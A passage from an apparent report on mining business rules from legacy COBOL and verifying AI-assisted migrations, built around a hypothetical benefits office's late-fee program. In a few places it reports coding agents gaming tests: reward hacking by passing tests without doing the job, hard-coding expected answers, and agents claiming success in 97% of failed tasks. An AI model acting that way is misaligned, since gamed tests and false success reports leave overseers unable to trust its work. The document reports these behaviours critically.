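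The developers had also informally tried using a model without the parser. It invented more, covered less of the programs' structure and cost more to run. This is unsurprising, because a parser lists all three conditions in the late-fee loop, which makes a missing rule easy to notice, while a summary of raw code can omit District 07 without any visible gap. The symbol table also exposes a made-up field name immediately. But none of these checks would catch the flood relief, because the lines behind the rule exist and the condition is right. The developers acknowledge that links to the code cannot guarantee correctness, and advise treating recovered rules as candidates for review, not as approved policies.

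Size is another reason to parse the code first. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a code model that could take in only 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, fewer than many COBOL files contain. Software extracted the variables and the calls between paragraphs, and the model used that context to explain each paragraph. A second model merged the explanations into one for each file, then one for the whole project, following the dependencies between files. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but an institution's code can run to hundreds of millions of lines, so something still has to determine which pieces belong together.

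Commercial tools follow a similar order. IBM's translation product uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to guide its model, according to *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation*. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*, a guide to its Mainframe Assessment Tool, describes agents that parse the code, identify the decision logic and write the rules in Gherkin, a plain-text notation for test scenarios. The user names one module as the entry point, and the tool adds the programs it depends on. Every rule starts with the status "Awaiting review". A reviewer can mark it as validated or obsolete, and the tool leaves obsolete rules out of the new specification. A reviewer who mistook District 07 for a leftover could end the exemption by marking its rule obsolete.

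*AgentModernize* also parses the code first, and it gives each rule a confidence score for how clearly the agent could extract it. The District 07 exemption would presumably score high because line 215 of the COBOL is very clear, but the score doesn't measure whether the exemption should exist.

### Inferring rules from past runs

When the source code is missing or badly tangled, it can make sense to study the program's behaviour instead. One way is to look for *likely invariants*, which are properties that held in every observed run of the program. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail the best-known tool for this, Daikon.

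Daikon records the values of variables each time a procedure starts or ends. It checks them against 75 kinds of property, such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b" and "y = ax + b", and discards any property that a recorded value contradicts. It then estimates how likely each remaining property would be to appear by chance in random data, and reports those whose probability is below a limit the user sets. Recording values from inside a program normally means adding instructions to it, but Daikon also accepts spreadsheet data. The benefits office could therefore give it a year of repayments, with columns for the days late, the district, the reason code and the fee.

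On that data, Daikon might report that the fee is never below 0 or above 15. It can also find conditional properties if it is given a suitable condition, which a user or a clustering tool can supply. With "fee = 15" as the condition, it could report that the repayment was always at least 31 days late, and with "district = 07", that the fee was always 0. But a small district where everyone happened to pay on time would produce the same result, and only the statistical test guards against mistaking that coincidence for an exemption.

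Ernst and colleagues describe a similar mistake. In a program that manages a stack of items, Daikon reported that no item on the stack was ever null, or empty. The program had no such requirement, but the tests had never put a null item on the stack. In the same way, "x > 0" may mean only that nobody tried zero or a negative number. They suggest using such results to improve the tests, which is sensible for a programmer but less useful for an office whose only runs are last year's cases.

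The fixed library of properties is another limit, and language models can help with it. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) presents Oca, a tool that has a model propose properties from a Java program's source code, then discards those that the program's tests contradict. In samples inspected by hand, 18% of Oca's properties held in the tests but not in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. Oca's properties also exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while Daikon's exposed 4. However, Oca needs the source code, and it still accepts any property that at least one test exercises and none contradicts.

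Inferred properties also describe the program as it is, including its bugs. For that reason, *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes Daikon's method as better suited to checking that a new version behaves like the old one than to finding functional bugs. *SemLoc* (2026) reports supporting evidence from running Daikon on the passing tests of 809 faulty programs. In 451 of them, no failing test violated any inferred property.

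### Probing the program from outside

An office can also feed the legacy program invented cases and watch for changes in the output. *BlackBoxToBlueprint* (Rathore, 2025) automates this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The software alters an input slightly and earns a point whenever the legacy program's output changes, so it learns to look for inputs where a small change alters the decision.

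The method records the inputs just before each flip and sorts them into four groups of similar cases. It then fits a decision tree, which predicts a case's group through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Rathore treats the thresholds in these questions as approximations of the system's rules.

The tests used three small programs written for the purpose, with known logic. The first switched category when its one input passed 5.0, and the tree split the cases at 4.89, 4.92 and 4.96. The second had boundaries at −2 and 2, and the tree found −2.08 and 2.06. The third had two inputs and changed its output when either crossed zero. The tree's thresholds were −1.29, 1.18 and −1.37, which show that both inputs matter but are poor estimates of zero.

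Rathore concludes that the rules accurately reflect the programs' logic, which seems overstated for the program with two inputs. The trees also predict group numbers rather than the system's outputs, so a person still has to work out each rule's consequence. Rathore lists the use of dummy systems as a main limitation and leaves real systems to future work.

The late-fee program is tiny, but it would be harder in some ways. Its 30-day boundary suits the method well because days form a scale that the learner can move along. District codes form no such scale, so testing District 06 or 08 gives no hint that 07 is special. The learner would also have to try 07 on a repayment more than 30 days late without X9, since in every other case the fee is zero whatever the district. If reason codes are two characters long and can use any letter or digit, there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 of them, and only one triggers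 the hold. A computer could try them all here, but the combinations soon become unmanageable in a claims record with hundreds of fields. A team that has the source can read "X9", "07" and 30 in the slice and probe around those values.

### Tables, schedules and reasons

If the office had put its exempt districts in a database table, line 215 would check whether the district was in the table, and a slice would yield the rule "if the district is exempt, charge no fee" without saying which districts were exempt. Past runs and probes that included the right districts could show the effect of the table's current contents, but not that someone can edit the table without changing the program. Cosentino and colleagues note that rules can sit in any layer of a system, including checks on input screens and database triggers, actions the database runs automatically when data changes. Anyone mining the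 code needs to collect these as well.

Job schedules can hold rules too. The program charges only one late fee per repayment because an earlier job leaves out repayments that already have a fee. An analyst can find this rule by reading both jobs, and Google Cloud's tool accepts JCL, the language that tells an IBM mainframe which programs to run. The scheduler's calendar can have subtler effects. If the scheduler skipped public holidays, a family that reached day 31 on a holiday and paid that day would escape the fee. That extra day isn't in the program's code, and a record of the program's runs would show the family only on earlier nights, before the fee was due. The payment records would show a repayment 31 days late with no fee, which an analyst might mistake for an error.

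Other rules are not in the code at all. BRCommunity's *Business Rules Discovery from Existing Applications* points out that some may be in manual processes or outside systems, so an analyst must reconcile the mined rules with documents and with what people know. The reasons for a rule usually have to come from these sources too, unless a programmer left a comment. Slicing finds the test for X9, past runs show held cases, and a probe with X9 produces another hold. But the program has no field for a bereavement, so none of these results would lead an analyst to ask about one.

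## How accurate rule mining is, and what the scores measure

Researchers score a rule-mining tool against a list of the rules it should have found. This list, called the *gold standard* or ground truth, is usually written by experts. Precision is the share of the tool's rules that match one on the list, and recall is the share of the listed rules that the tool found. Many studies combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

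Suppose an expert lists four rules for the late-fee program: the 15-dollar fee after 30 days, the hold for X9, the exemption for District 07 and the limit of one fee per repayment. A tool that reads only this program finds the first three but misses the limit, because an earlier job enforces it. The tool also wrongly reports the end-of-file test as a rule. Its precision (the share of reported rules that are on the list) and recall (the share of listed rules that it reports) are both 75%, and so is F1, though published scores are often lower.

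### Scores for extracting rules

Shah and colleagues tested their tool A-COBREX on 27 annotated programs. It had 74.12% recall and 62.21% precision, counting "fuzzy" matches, in which the extracted rule need not be identical to the annotated one. For a program with 100 real rules, that would mean roughly 74 found, 26 missed and 45 false entries. An analyst can remove the false entries by checking them against the code, but the output doesn't show which 26 rules are missing.

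Language models did better in *LLM Vs Rule-Based*, which compared a model-based tool, COBRAIN, with the older COBREX. Against a ground truth that the researchers compiled by hand, COBRAIN had an F1 of 0.73 and COBREX 0.59. Measured against COBREX's output instead, COBRAIN had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.746, so it reported nothing that COBREX hadn't and left out about a quarter of what COBREX had reported. If both comparisons used the same programs, COBRAIN scored higher because it left out COBREX's mistakes, not because it found rules that COBREX had missed. Over 80% of the 28 participants in the reading test preferred COBRAIN's rules, but the test measured how clear the rules were, not whether they were correct.

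Scores were higher on small, invented programs. *AgentModernize* used eight, each 195 to 310 lines long. With GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, its tool averaged 92.3% recall and 90.2% precision on 106 gold rules, but few behaviour tests passed after it rewrote the programs. In a program for escalating faults, it missed three of the 13 rules, and all three involved thresholds inside nested conditions.

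Precision also depends on how complete the annotator's list is. For one order-validation program, the annotator listed 12 rules and the tool reported 25, so its precision was 48%. The researchers judged the extra rules to be plausible business decisions that the annotator had left out. If the list had included them, the same output would have scored close to 100%.

The largest test was at the financial company with more than 3.4 million lines of code. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements* (2026), Kalohia worked with experts to select a sample of 158 of the company's 881 programs that covered the main types and some highly complex cases. The gold set contained 984 business rules, and the main reported result was 93%.

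It is unclear what the 93% measures. The abstract describes it as agreement with rules that experts wrote, but the evaluation section calls it precision against a manual analysis of the code. Two experts judged a sample of the tool's rules, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. Missed rules would lower agreement with a list of 984 rules but wouldn't affect precision. The results section doesn't report recall, though the failure analysis mentions missing rules. The 93% therefore suggests how far to trust a rule that the tool reports, but gives little indication of how many it misses.

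Kalohia also counted the errors that human analysts made on the same code. In online programs, the analysts made 2,230 errors and the tool made 2,398. Across all four categories of code, the analysts made 5,492 and the tool 5,950, about 8% more. The paper divides these counts by lines of code, most of which contain no rule, so the tool's error rate for online programs is only 0.14%. If the whole portfolio had as many rules per program as the sample, about six, it would contain about 5,500 rules, fewer than the tool's 5,950 errors. So either the count includes faults in other outputs, such as the maps of how data moves between programs, or the 93% doesn't hold across the portfolio.

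The human figures also affect how to interpret every other study. If experienced analysts make nearly as many errors as the tool, a gold list written by such analysts will contain errors, and some of a tool's apparent mistakes may be errors in the list.

### Questions without answer options

A rule-mining tool has to state each rule itself, which is harder than recognising the right one among several. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, measured the difference by asking models questions about two COBOL systems, first with a choice of answers and then without. One system was the public code that priced hospital outpatient claims for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The other was an internal IBM transaction-processing system.

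Without the options, accuracy on the Medicare code fell by a reported 30 to 60 percentage points, though individual falls ranged from 22 to 62 points. On the IBM system, it fell by about 23 to 49 points. With about 32,000 tokens of Medicare code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 98.4% to 62.3%. With 512,000 tokens, it dropped from 94% to 32%.

Guessing explains only part of the difference. A model that knew 62.3% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 72%, not 98.4%. The options must also have helped the model recognise answers it could not produce. Another model marked the open answers, so strict marking may account for some of the difference.

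Swimm, which sells a competing product, used the same outpatient code in a test of Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model. It ran Claude Code three times on each of two Medicare programs, after removing their explanatory comments. Swimm audited 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program, which had 4,692 lines. Twenty had descriptions too vague to use (such as "Sum, move, zero"), seven were attributed to the wrong place or year, and 11 were missing a condition. These faults affected about 14% of the audited rules, assuming no rule had more than one.

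On the larger program, which has 18,835 lines, three identical runs produced 140, 199 and 226 rules. The run with the most rules contained nine wrong dollar amounts, including a limit of $1,300 that should have been $1,288. All three runs missed the main payment calculation, a 70-line paragraph. In *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, Swimm's technology chief, Rosenbaum, attributes such gaps to the agent choosing what to read next based on what it has already read, which doesn't guarantee that it reads every paragraph.

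Swimm has an interest in the result, a perfect score for its own product, but the programs are public, so others can repeat the test. The lost conditions are also a plausible kind of error, because a rule with a missing condition still reads well and causes no error message. In *Legacy-Bench*, a benchmark from another vendor, Factory, agents were best at fixing bugs in Java, where they could see from the error messages what had gone wrong, and worst in COBOL.

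These extraction and comprehension figures all predate the models of late 2026. The COBOL results for newer models mainly measure migration. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% on Vals AI's *Code Migration*, which also covers modern languages, and Smith reported on OpenAI's own migration tests. Newer models probably extract rules more accurately too, but neither result shows by how much.

### Twenty rules in one decision

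Suppose a decision draws on 20 mined rules, each with a 93% chance of being right regardless of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.93<sup>20</sup>, or about 23%. On average, 1.4 of the 20 would be wrong. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each rule would need about a 99.7% chance of being right. By the same calculation, a tool with 92.3% recall would find all 20 rules about 20% of the time.

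A rule set with one wrong rule can still give the right result in most cases. If the late-fee rule is wrong only about day 30, the error affects only repayments exactly 30 days late. But an agent applies the same rules to everyone, so it will make the same mistake for every family whose case meets the conditions, and the errors won't average out across families.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but errors in rules mined from one system often have a common cause. If a model misinterpreted WS-DL as a count of working days, every rule that used WS-DL would be wrong. In Swimm's test, all 11 rules that lost a condition lost the same one, a check that the claim contained more than zero units. Maharaj and colleagues found that models did worse on material near the beginning of a long input, particularly in COBOL, so errors may cluster in rules that are close together in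 a file.

Clustered errors make a perfect set more likely. In the extreme case, each decision's 20 rules would be either all right or all wrong, and 93% of decisions would have a perfect set. There would still be an average of 1.4 wrong rules per decision, but all the errors would be in the other 7% of decisions. With an average accuracy of 93% and errors that tend to occur together, the chance of a perfect set is between 23% and 93%. It could be lower if complicated decisions depend on rules that are harder than average to extract.

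Shared errors are also harder to detect. Running the tool again and comparing the results would not have revealed the missing payment calculation in Swimm's test, because all three runs missed it.

### Estimating confidence without reference answers

Most institutions have no gold list for their own code, so they need another way to decide which rules to trust. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, published in November 2026, proposes having three models summarise the same piece of COBOL. A separate model judges how far the summaries agree. The method combines this agreement with a measure of how certain the summarising model was of its wording to produce a confidence score, and lowers the score if the summary leaves out important code.

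The evaluation left out the agreement between models, which is the method's central idea. The researchers generated summaries with one older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and based the confidence score on its certainty and on how much of the code each summary covered. They describe a test on 100 pieces of code, but the results add up to only 30:

| Confidence | Summaries | Acceptable to experts |
|---|---|---|
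| High | 17 | 16 |
| Medium | 10 | 6 |
| Low | 3 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 22 |

The score separated better summaries from worse ones. The researchers suggest that organisations could use the high-confidence summaries without review. This seems premature because there were only 17 of them, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be as low as 71%.

The agreement check would help only if the models made different mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot detect an error that all the models and the judge share. The benefits office's X9 code could easily lead to such an error, because every model given the manual would repeat the manual's definition and the judge would see no disagreement.

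### Gold rules that come from the code

An expert reading the late-fee program would probably make the same mistake about X9. The main weakness of gold-standard scores as evidence about intent is that the experts usually get their rules from the same code that the tool reads, so the scores measure how closely the tool's rules match the code's as-built behaviour.

Kalohia compared the tool's rules with a manual analysis of the code. For *AgentModernize*, GPT-4o listed candidate rules from the code, and one annotator edited the list, removing about a third of the candidates. The annotations for A-COBREX describe rules in programs, so they presumably also come mostly from the code. None of these studies reports asking the people with authority over a rule whether they endorsed it.

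If the gold list for the late-fee program came from its code and the manual's definition of X9, possible outputs would score as follows:

| Rule that a tool reports | Score against the gold list | Compared with the office's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the fee after more than 30 days | Right | Unsettled |
| Charge the fee at 30 days or more | Wrong | Unsettled |
| Charge no fee in District 07 | Right | Unsettled |
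| Hold the case if the address is unknown | Right | Misses why clerks usually enter X9 |
| Give bereaved families some relief | Invented | Probably right, but nobody has defined the relief |

A tool could score 100% on this list without establishing anything the office intended. It would lose marks for reporting the only rule in the table that comes close to X9's purpose.

The same problem arises with a real mistake in the French benefits simulator, which omitted the exemption in Article L755-12. An expert who wrote gold rules from the simulator's code would have left the exemption out too. A tool that included it, perhaps because its model had learned the statute in training, would have scored lower on precision even though the exemption is in the law.

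*CoSTAR* generated its training programs from written descriptions of what they were meant to do. It did not use those descriptions as the final reference summaries, because a description written before the code could not include constraints that the code introduced. The prompt for explaining variables tells the model not to infer business meaning unless it is explicitly stated. For the public test set, one engineer wrote each reference summary, and two others checked it against the code and its data declarations.

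These choices make sense for a migration, where engineers need to know about every constraint, such as a 999.99 limit on the amount owed. But that limit may exist only because a programmer chose a short field, so a summary's high score for mentioning it would not show that the office meant to cap anyone's debt.

As before, B(x) is the program's output for a case x and I(x) is the set of acceptable outcomes. Let D(x) be the outcome that a mined description predicts. Scoring descriptions against gold rules drawn from the code roughly measures how often D(x) = B(x). An intent score would measure how often D(x) belongs to I(x), leaving out cases where I(x) is undefined. For a perfectly faithful description, D(x) always equals B(x), so its intent score is the share of cases in which the program already behaves as intended. The extraction studies do not measure that share, and more accurate extraction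 cannot increase it.

Fidelity to the code is still worth measuring. The director can't decide whether to keep the District 07 exemption if the tool fails to report it, and if the tool omits a condition from a rule, the director could approve something the program never did.

### Using the program to check the description

Testing a description against the program's behavior avoids some of the problems with gold lists. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) does this with 200 COBOL programs from public repositories. A model writes documentation for a program, and software extracts testable claims from it, such as that a premium is the base rate multiplied by a risk factor. The software then runs the original program on chosen inputs and checks whether the results fit the claim.

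These behavioural checks account for half the score. Another 30% depends on how much of the program's structure and rules the documentation covers, and 20% on its quality. A model can't do well by being vague, because documentation with no testable claims gets zero on the behavioural checks. The test environment can't run calls to databases or mainframe transaction systems, so the benchmark uses pattern matching for those instead.

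The five models and tools scored from 86% to 92% overall, but their scores on the behavioural part ranged only from 89% to 91%. These behavioural scores don't support Nikita and Thiyagarajan's conclusion that specialised COBOL tools significantly outperform general models. Legacy Insights, the top tool overall, scored 90% on behaviour, one point below the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4. Its overall lead came from documentation quality, where it scored 96% and Claude scored 78%. There is no human baseline.

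Running the program can settle a dispute between a tool and an annotator about what the code does. This method also gives partial credit for a rule that is right about most inputs, if the tests include enough of them. But it relies more than a gold list does on the assumption that the program is correct. In this benchmark, "the original program is the oracle", so a claim that the late fee applies on day 30 would always fail, even if a regulation required the fee that day.

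The documentation score also doesn't measure whether a stated reason is true. A small part of it gives more credit for words that signal an explanation than for words that merely describe, so an invented reason, such as flood relief for District 07, could raise the score.

### Writing the specification before the code

Another approach is to write the specification first and generate old-looking code from it. *Spec2COBOLRot* (Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher, 2026) did this for three programs, one each for banking, payroll and insurance. An AI agent drafted each specification from a real use case, and a COBOL expert validated it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then wrote a clean program from each specification and made it messier in stages, adding features found in 14 real payroll programs, such as tangled jumps and unused variables. Researchers could run a mining tool on the messy program and compare the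 rules it extracts with a specification that did not come from the code.

The method doesn't yet produce reliable test programs. The messy program gave the same outputs as the clean one on the test data in only five of nine runs. Experts who reviewed the programs also found them too clean for real industrial COBOL.

Espinasse and colleagues treat the four changed programs as a shortcoming and suggest checking behaviour after every stage. That is right if the aim is to test how well a tool reads code. But a test of whether a tool can recover intent should include some programs that depart from their specifications, as old programs often do. The researchers would need to introduce those departures deliberately and record each one, so that they could see whether a tool reported a departure as a rule or flagged it as a possible mistake. To make the test fair, they would also need to give the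 tool some evidence besides the code, such as a manual, a file of past decisions or a person who could answer questions.

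## Copying the behaviour instead of recovering the intent

If the benefits office can't tell which of its program's rules it intends, it could reproduce whatever the program does. The argument is that the office accepts the old system, having charged fees with it for decades, so it should also accept a replacement that gives the same outputs. The office can observe the old system's outputs, so a project team can compare the new program's outputs with them.

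As before, B(x) is the old program's output for a case x, and I(x) is the set of outcomes the responsible authority would accept. Let N(x) be the new program's output. If, for every x, B(x) belongs to I(x) and N(x) = B(x), then N(x) belongs to I(x) for every x. The argument is valid, and nobody has to write I down, which saves months of reading statutes and finding retired clerks. But both conditions must hold for every case, including untested ones.

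### The old program as oracle

A *characterization test* takes its expected result from the old program instead of from a specification, the usual source. The team runs the old program on an input and records the output, right or wrong. If the late-fee program adds no fee to a repayment that is exactly 30 days late, a test of that case will fail any new program that adds one.

*Differential testing* feeds the same inputs to both programs and reports every difference in their outputs. Software can generate the inputs, so a team can compare thousands of cases without working out any answers by hand. In *parallel running*, both systems process the institution's real work for weeks or months, but only the old system's results take effect.

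All three methods use the old program as the oracle. It suits this purpose well because it produces an output for any input it accepts and, under the same conditions, produces the same output each time. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that migrate Java code, notes that a program can compile and pass its tests without preserving the original's behaviour. Agents may also reward hack, which here means passing the tests without doing the job. When there is no formal specification, *FreshBrew* recommends tests that exercise as much of the code as possible.

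### Finding inputs for the rarely used code

Old systems often have little test data, and everyday cases tend to follow the same few paths through the code. Testers therefore measure *branch coverage*, the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests trigger at least once. The late-fee loop has three IF statements, so it has six outcomes, while a large program has thousands.

Ferenczi and colleagues at American Express built the Locksmith Loop to reach more of the code's branches. A conventional translator, not a language model, first converts the COBOL to Java. Stand-ins called mocks then replace the databases, files and other programs that the code normally calls. Six search algorithms look for inputs and mock responses that trigger new branches. One covers every pair of values that any two fields can take.

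When two rounds in a row find nothing new, the loop selects a section of code that no input has reached. It makes the same change to the COBOL and the Java so that execution can reach that section, using an AI agent to devise the change if no earlier one fits. The loop keeps the change only if it adds coverage and the two programs still enter the same sections, perform the same external operations and end with the same values. The search then resumes from the newly reached code.

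The team tried this on three programs, then developed a successor method. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) applies that method to a much larger program.

| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branches covered | Accepted tests in which the Java matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-source program | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) | All |
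| Medium open-source program | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) | All 38 |
| Internal program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) | All 166 |
| Large program, successor method | 33,429 | 2,973 of 3,806 (78.1%) | All 849 |

The first paper's abstract reports nearly complete coverage of both open-source programs. In the medium program, this is true of the sections of code, where the tests entered 24 of 25, but not of the branches.

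The process could finish only when the programs agreed, so their perfect agreement is less remarkable. Whenever they differed, the agent proposed a correction to the translator and the tests ran again. On the internal program, 105 of the 166 runs came from the phase in which the loop forced execution into parts of the code. Those runs show that the Java matches the COBOL in those parts, but not that a real case could ever reach them.

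The successor method counts a test only if it starts at the program's normal entry point and gives the same results when repeated. Each test consists of starting values and a "tape" that lists, in order, the response to every external operation. A typical test on the large program involved about 244 external operations. The comparisons exposed 61 defects in the Java code, and the team fixed them.

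To find out what agreement on 849 tests was worth, Ferenczi and colleagues then planted 450 defects in the Java, one at a time. The tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. Among defects in code that the tests reached, the results depended heavily on the kind of mistake:

| Planted defect | Caught |
|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 of 43 |
| Deleted call to a section of code | 40 of 40 |
| Reversed condition | 39 of 42 |
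| Changed comparison sign | 22 of 43 |
| AND swapped with OR | 13 of 45 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 0 of 35 |

The researchers planted equal numbers of ten kinds of defect, so 47.6% is not an estimate of how many real mistakes such tests would catch. The differences between kinds are more informative. The tests were good at detecting missing steps but poor at detecting slightly wrong numbers, because they rarely used values at the edge of a rule. The researchers examined 32 defects that the tests missed. Detecting 26 of them would have required an input that none of the relevant tests contained, and the other six did not change the program's behaviour.

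In the benefits office, tests like these would almost certainly catch a new program that stopped saving records. They could easily miss a change from "more than 30 days" to "30 days or more", unless one included a repayment exactly 30 days late. A change in rounding would be even harder to catch. If the office charged 1.5% interest on a debt of $250.50, the exact amount would be $3.7575. COBOL cuts this to $3.75 unless the programmer asks for rounding, while a Java version that rounded it would charge $3.76. The extra cent matters little to one family, but a bank may apply the same calculation to millions of accounts.

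### Letting an agent write the replacement

The American Express team used agents mainly to find tests and repair a translator. If an agent writes the new program itself and has no old program to test it against, much more can be lost.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* examined software for managing shopping malls, written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had one attempt to reproduce each of 12 features, with no human corrections. The engineer who maintains the old system had listed 160 rules and 171 database operations in these features. The agent reproduced 70% of these 331 items: 92% for simple features, 81% for medium ones and 47% for the two most complex. A second engineer judged the rules independently and agreed with the first on 93% of them.

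Only six of the 100 failures were code that did the wrong thing, and the rest were omissions. In the old purchasing feature, the program could email the people who had to approve a request and hold the request until they acted. The new version created the request but emailed nobody. The agent also tended to miss rules that the old code expressed indirectly, such as a filter in the form that loaded a list of brands, or a setting that the program read from the database at startup. The District 07 exemption would probably survive because it is an explicit condition in the main code. It would be at greater risk if the office kept its exempt districts in a settings table.

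These results come from an agent working without an oracle, so they are stronger evidence against careless copying than against copying itself. A differential test that recorded external operations would have revealed the missing emails the first time it ran an approval. The agent could also have made many more attempts, since all 12 migrations together took 59 minutes and cost about $50.

Repeated attempts can go wrong, however. *AgentModernize* has one agent describe the program's behaviour before another writes any new code. The description is a *behavioural specification graph*. Each node is a business operation, such as validating an order, with conditions that must hold before and after it. Arrows show which operation follows and whether it does so always, conditionally, in parallel or after an error. The graph also includes conditions that must hold throughout. One node records that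 a suspended account cannot place orders, except an order to disconnect. The researchers had seen a real translation silently drop a suspended-account exemption that had been in use for 15 years.

Another agent then tests the new program against the graph and returns any failures for correction, up to three times. Across eight invented scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, the average share of tests passed was 23.0% with this feedback and 23.8% without it. Feedback raised three of the scores from zero to 25.0%, 43.6% and 53.3%, but it lowered the billing-disputes score from 75.8% to 12.1% because the corrections broke rules that had been working.

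Such low scores from an old model are weak evidence about current agents, and with stronger models a single prompt did better than the whole pipeline. The damage from corrections is still a useful warning, and *AgentModernize* suggests keeping the best version so far instead of the latest one. The American Express team also found that a repair could break tests that had passed before, so it reran its whole test collection, which took about 12 minutes for the large program.

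### What current models score

More recent models do much better. In Vals AI's Code Migration test, a model must rewrite a working program in another language, and hidden tests then check the result's behaviour. The model must convert each of 30 command-line programs into four other languages, and ten COBOL programs into Java. A separate check gives a score of zero to any submission that merely wraps the original program or hard-codes the expected answers.

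On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17%. COBOL counts for a quarter of the total, which implies that Sonnet 5.5 also passed about 70% of the COBOL tests. Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which revises the tests and runs the models in different agent software, so the two versions' scores may not be comparable.

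A score of 70% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of programs that work. Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced the tested behaviour in six of the 120 command-line migrations. Vals AI describes it as the only model to do this for any of them, though its commentary doesn't cover the two models that led the October ranking. Fable 5's overall score was only 55.06%, so the model with the best average doesn't necessarily finish the most programs.

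A program can pass most of its tests and still cause an institution to make incorrect payments. In a payroll task from an earlier result by Factory, which sells a coding agent, the agent deducted $275 for health cover instead of $125. The error carried into the totals, yet 24 of the 29 tests passed. In Factory's tests of April 2026, the best agent solved 42.5% of the tasks, and in 97% of failures the agent reported that it had succeeded. Those scores are out of date, but they are a good reason to rely on a comparison with the old program instead of the agent's own report.

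OpenAI's COBOL evaluation also requires a model to preserve a program's behaviour while moving it to another language. Smith reported that the newest models mostly succeed at this. *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, which OpenAI published on 19 October 2026, describes this evaluation and others for languages with relatively little public code to learn from. OpenAI notes that important business rules may survive only in the code. This is also a reason to copy the behaviour, because a team that doesn't know which lines matter is safer keeping them all.

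### Outputs that nobody compares

Parallel running offers the most realistic comparison, but it can miss rare differences. If the new program gives a different result in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no difference in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So after 10,000 cases without a difference, a team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. An agency that makes five million payments a month could still get up to 1,500 of them wrong.

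This calculation assumes that later cases resemble the ones in the comparison. A parallel run from March to May includes no year-end processing, and a quiet district may have no late repayments in those months. A nightly comparison would still catch some errors quickly, such as a fee charged a day early, because every overdue repayment that stays unpaid passes through its thirtieth day. The calculation does not apply to the 849 tests of the large COBOL program, because an agent built them to reach particular branches.

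Some systems, such as those that serve customers in real time, are hard to compare at all. Batch jobs are easier. A batch job, such as the nightly late-fee run, takes a file of inputs and produces predictable outputs, so an agent can revise its program until the outputs match. Cognition (2026), which sells coding agents, estimates that batch jobs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. The behaviour of real-time systems depends on decades of accumulated data, and as of April 2026 Cognition had found no safe isolated copy to test against and no clean pairs of inputs and outputs. The American Express tape gets around part of this problem by supplying the responses that a live database would have given.

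Timing is another difficulty, because B(x) describes one case at a time and an institution also relies on how the system handles many at once. Suppose two clerks record payments on the same debt at the same moment. The new system may handle each payment correctly when tested alone, but if it does not coordinate them, the second can overwrite the first. IBM argues that translating COBOL does not carry over the mainframe's transaction protection and other qualities. IBM has an interest in this argument because it sells mainframes, but the point is sound.

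A team also has to decide which outputs to compare. For the large program, Ferenczi and colleagues compared some output files exactly but ignored cosmetic differences in displayed text. For other files, they checked that the program wrote a record but not what the record contained. They left out runs that ended in an error. They say their method does not guarantee that the two programs will behave alike in live use.

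Each of these choices depends on what matters. Factory points out that old systems often exchange files with fixed column positions, so one missing space can cause the next system to reject a file. On a screen for clerks, the same space might not matter. So even a team that only wants to copy the old behaviour needs to know something about who uses each output and for what.

### What the office has accepted

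The claim that the institution accepts its old system also has limited support. The director has let the late-fee program run without knowing about X9 or District 07, so its continued use doesn't show that B(x) belongs to I(x) for each case.

An exact copy therefore includes every mistake and every rule that has outlived its purpose. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge this about the Locksmith Loop and regard it as the right outcome for a like-for-like migration. They explain that agreement between the programs shows they are compatible, but a team that wants to check correctness needs a specification from another source.

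Copying can even make an old mistake harder to remove. The District 07 exemption starts as one unexplained line, but the migration adds a test that fails if the code charges the fee there. A new programmer could reasonably take that test for a requirement. Marking each test as "observed" or "confirmed by the director" would take little effort and show which tests reflect confirmed requirements.

The results the office accepts may also come from the program and its staff together. Suppose the program charges a second late fee whenever a family changes district, and the clerks remove it by hand each Monday, so neither the families nor the director sees a problem. A new program that also charged the fee twice would match the old one, and would be acceptable as long as the clerks kept removing the extra charge. If the office then gave the Monday work to an agent, the agent could not tell from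 a comparison of the two programs which charges to remove. The same is true of the clerks' choice to enter X9.

### Copy first, correct afterwards

Defenders of copying can accept all of this and still recommend copying first. Their best argument is about what happens when a team translates the program and corrects its rules at the same time.

Suppose the team moves the late fee to day 30 during the rewrite, then runs both programs on last year's 40,000 late repayments and finds 1,100 differences. Some come from the deliberate change and others from a date field that the agent misread, and someone has to sort them. If the team had copied the old behaviour first, any difference would have been an error, and the comparison would have exposed the misread date. Once the two programs agreed, the team could have changed the late-fee line and rerun the comparison, and every difference would have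 come from that change.

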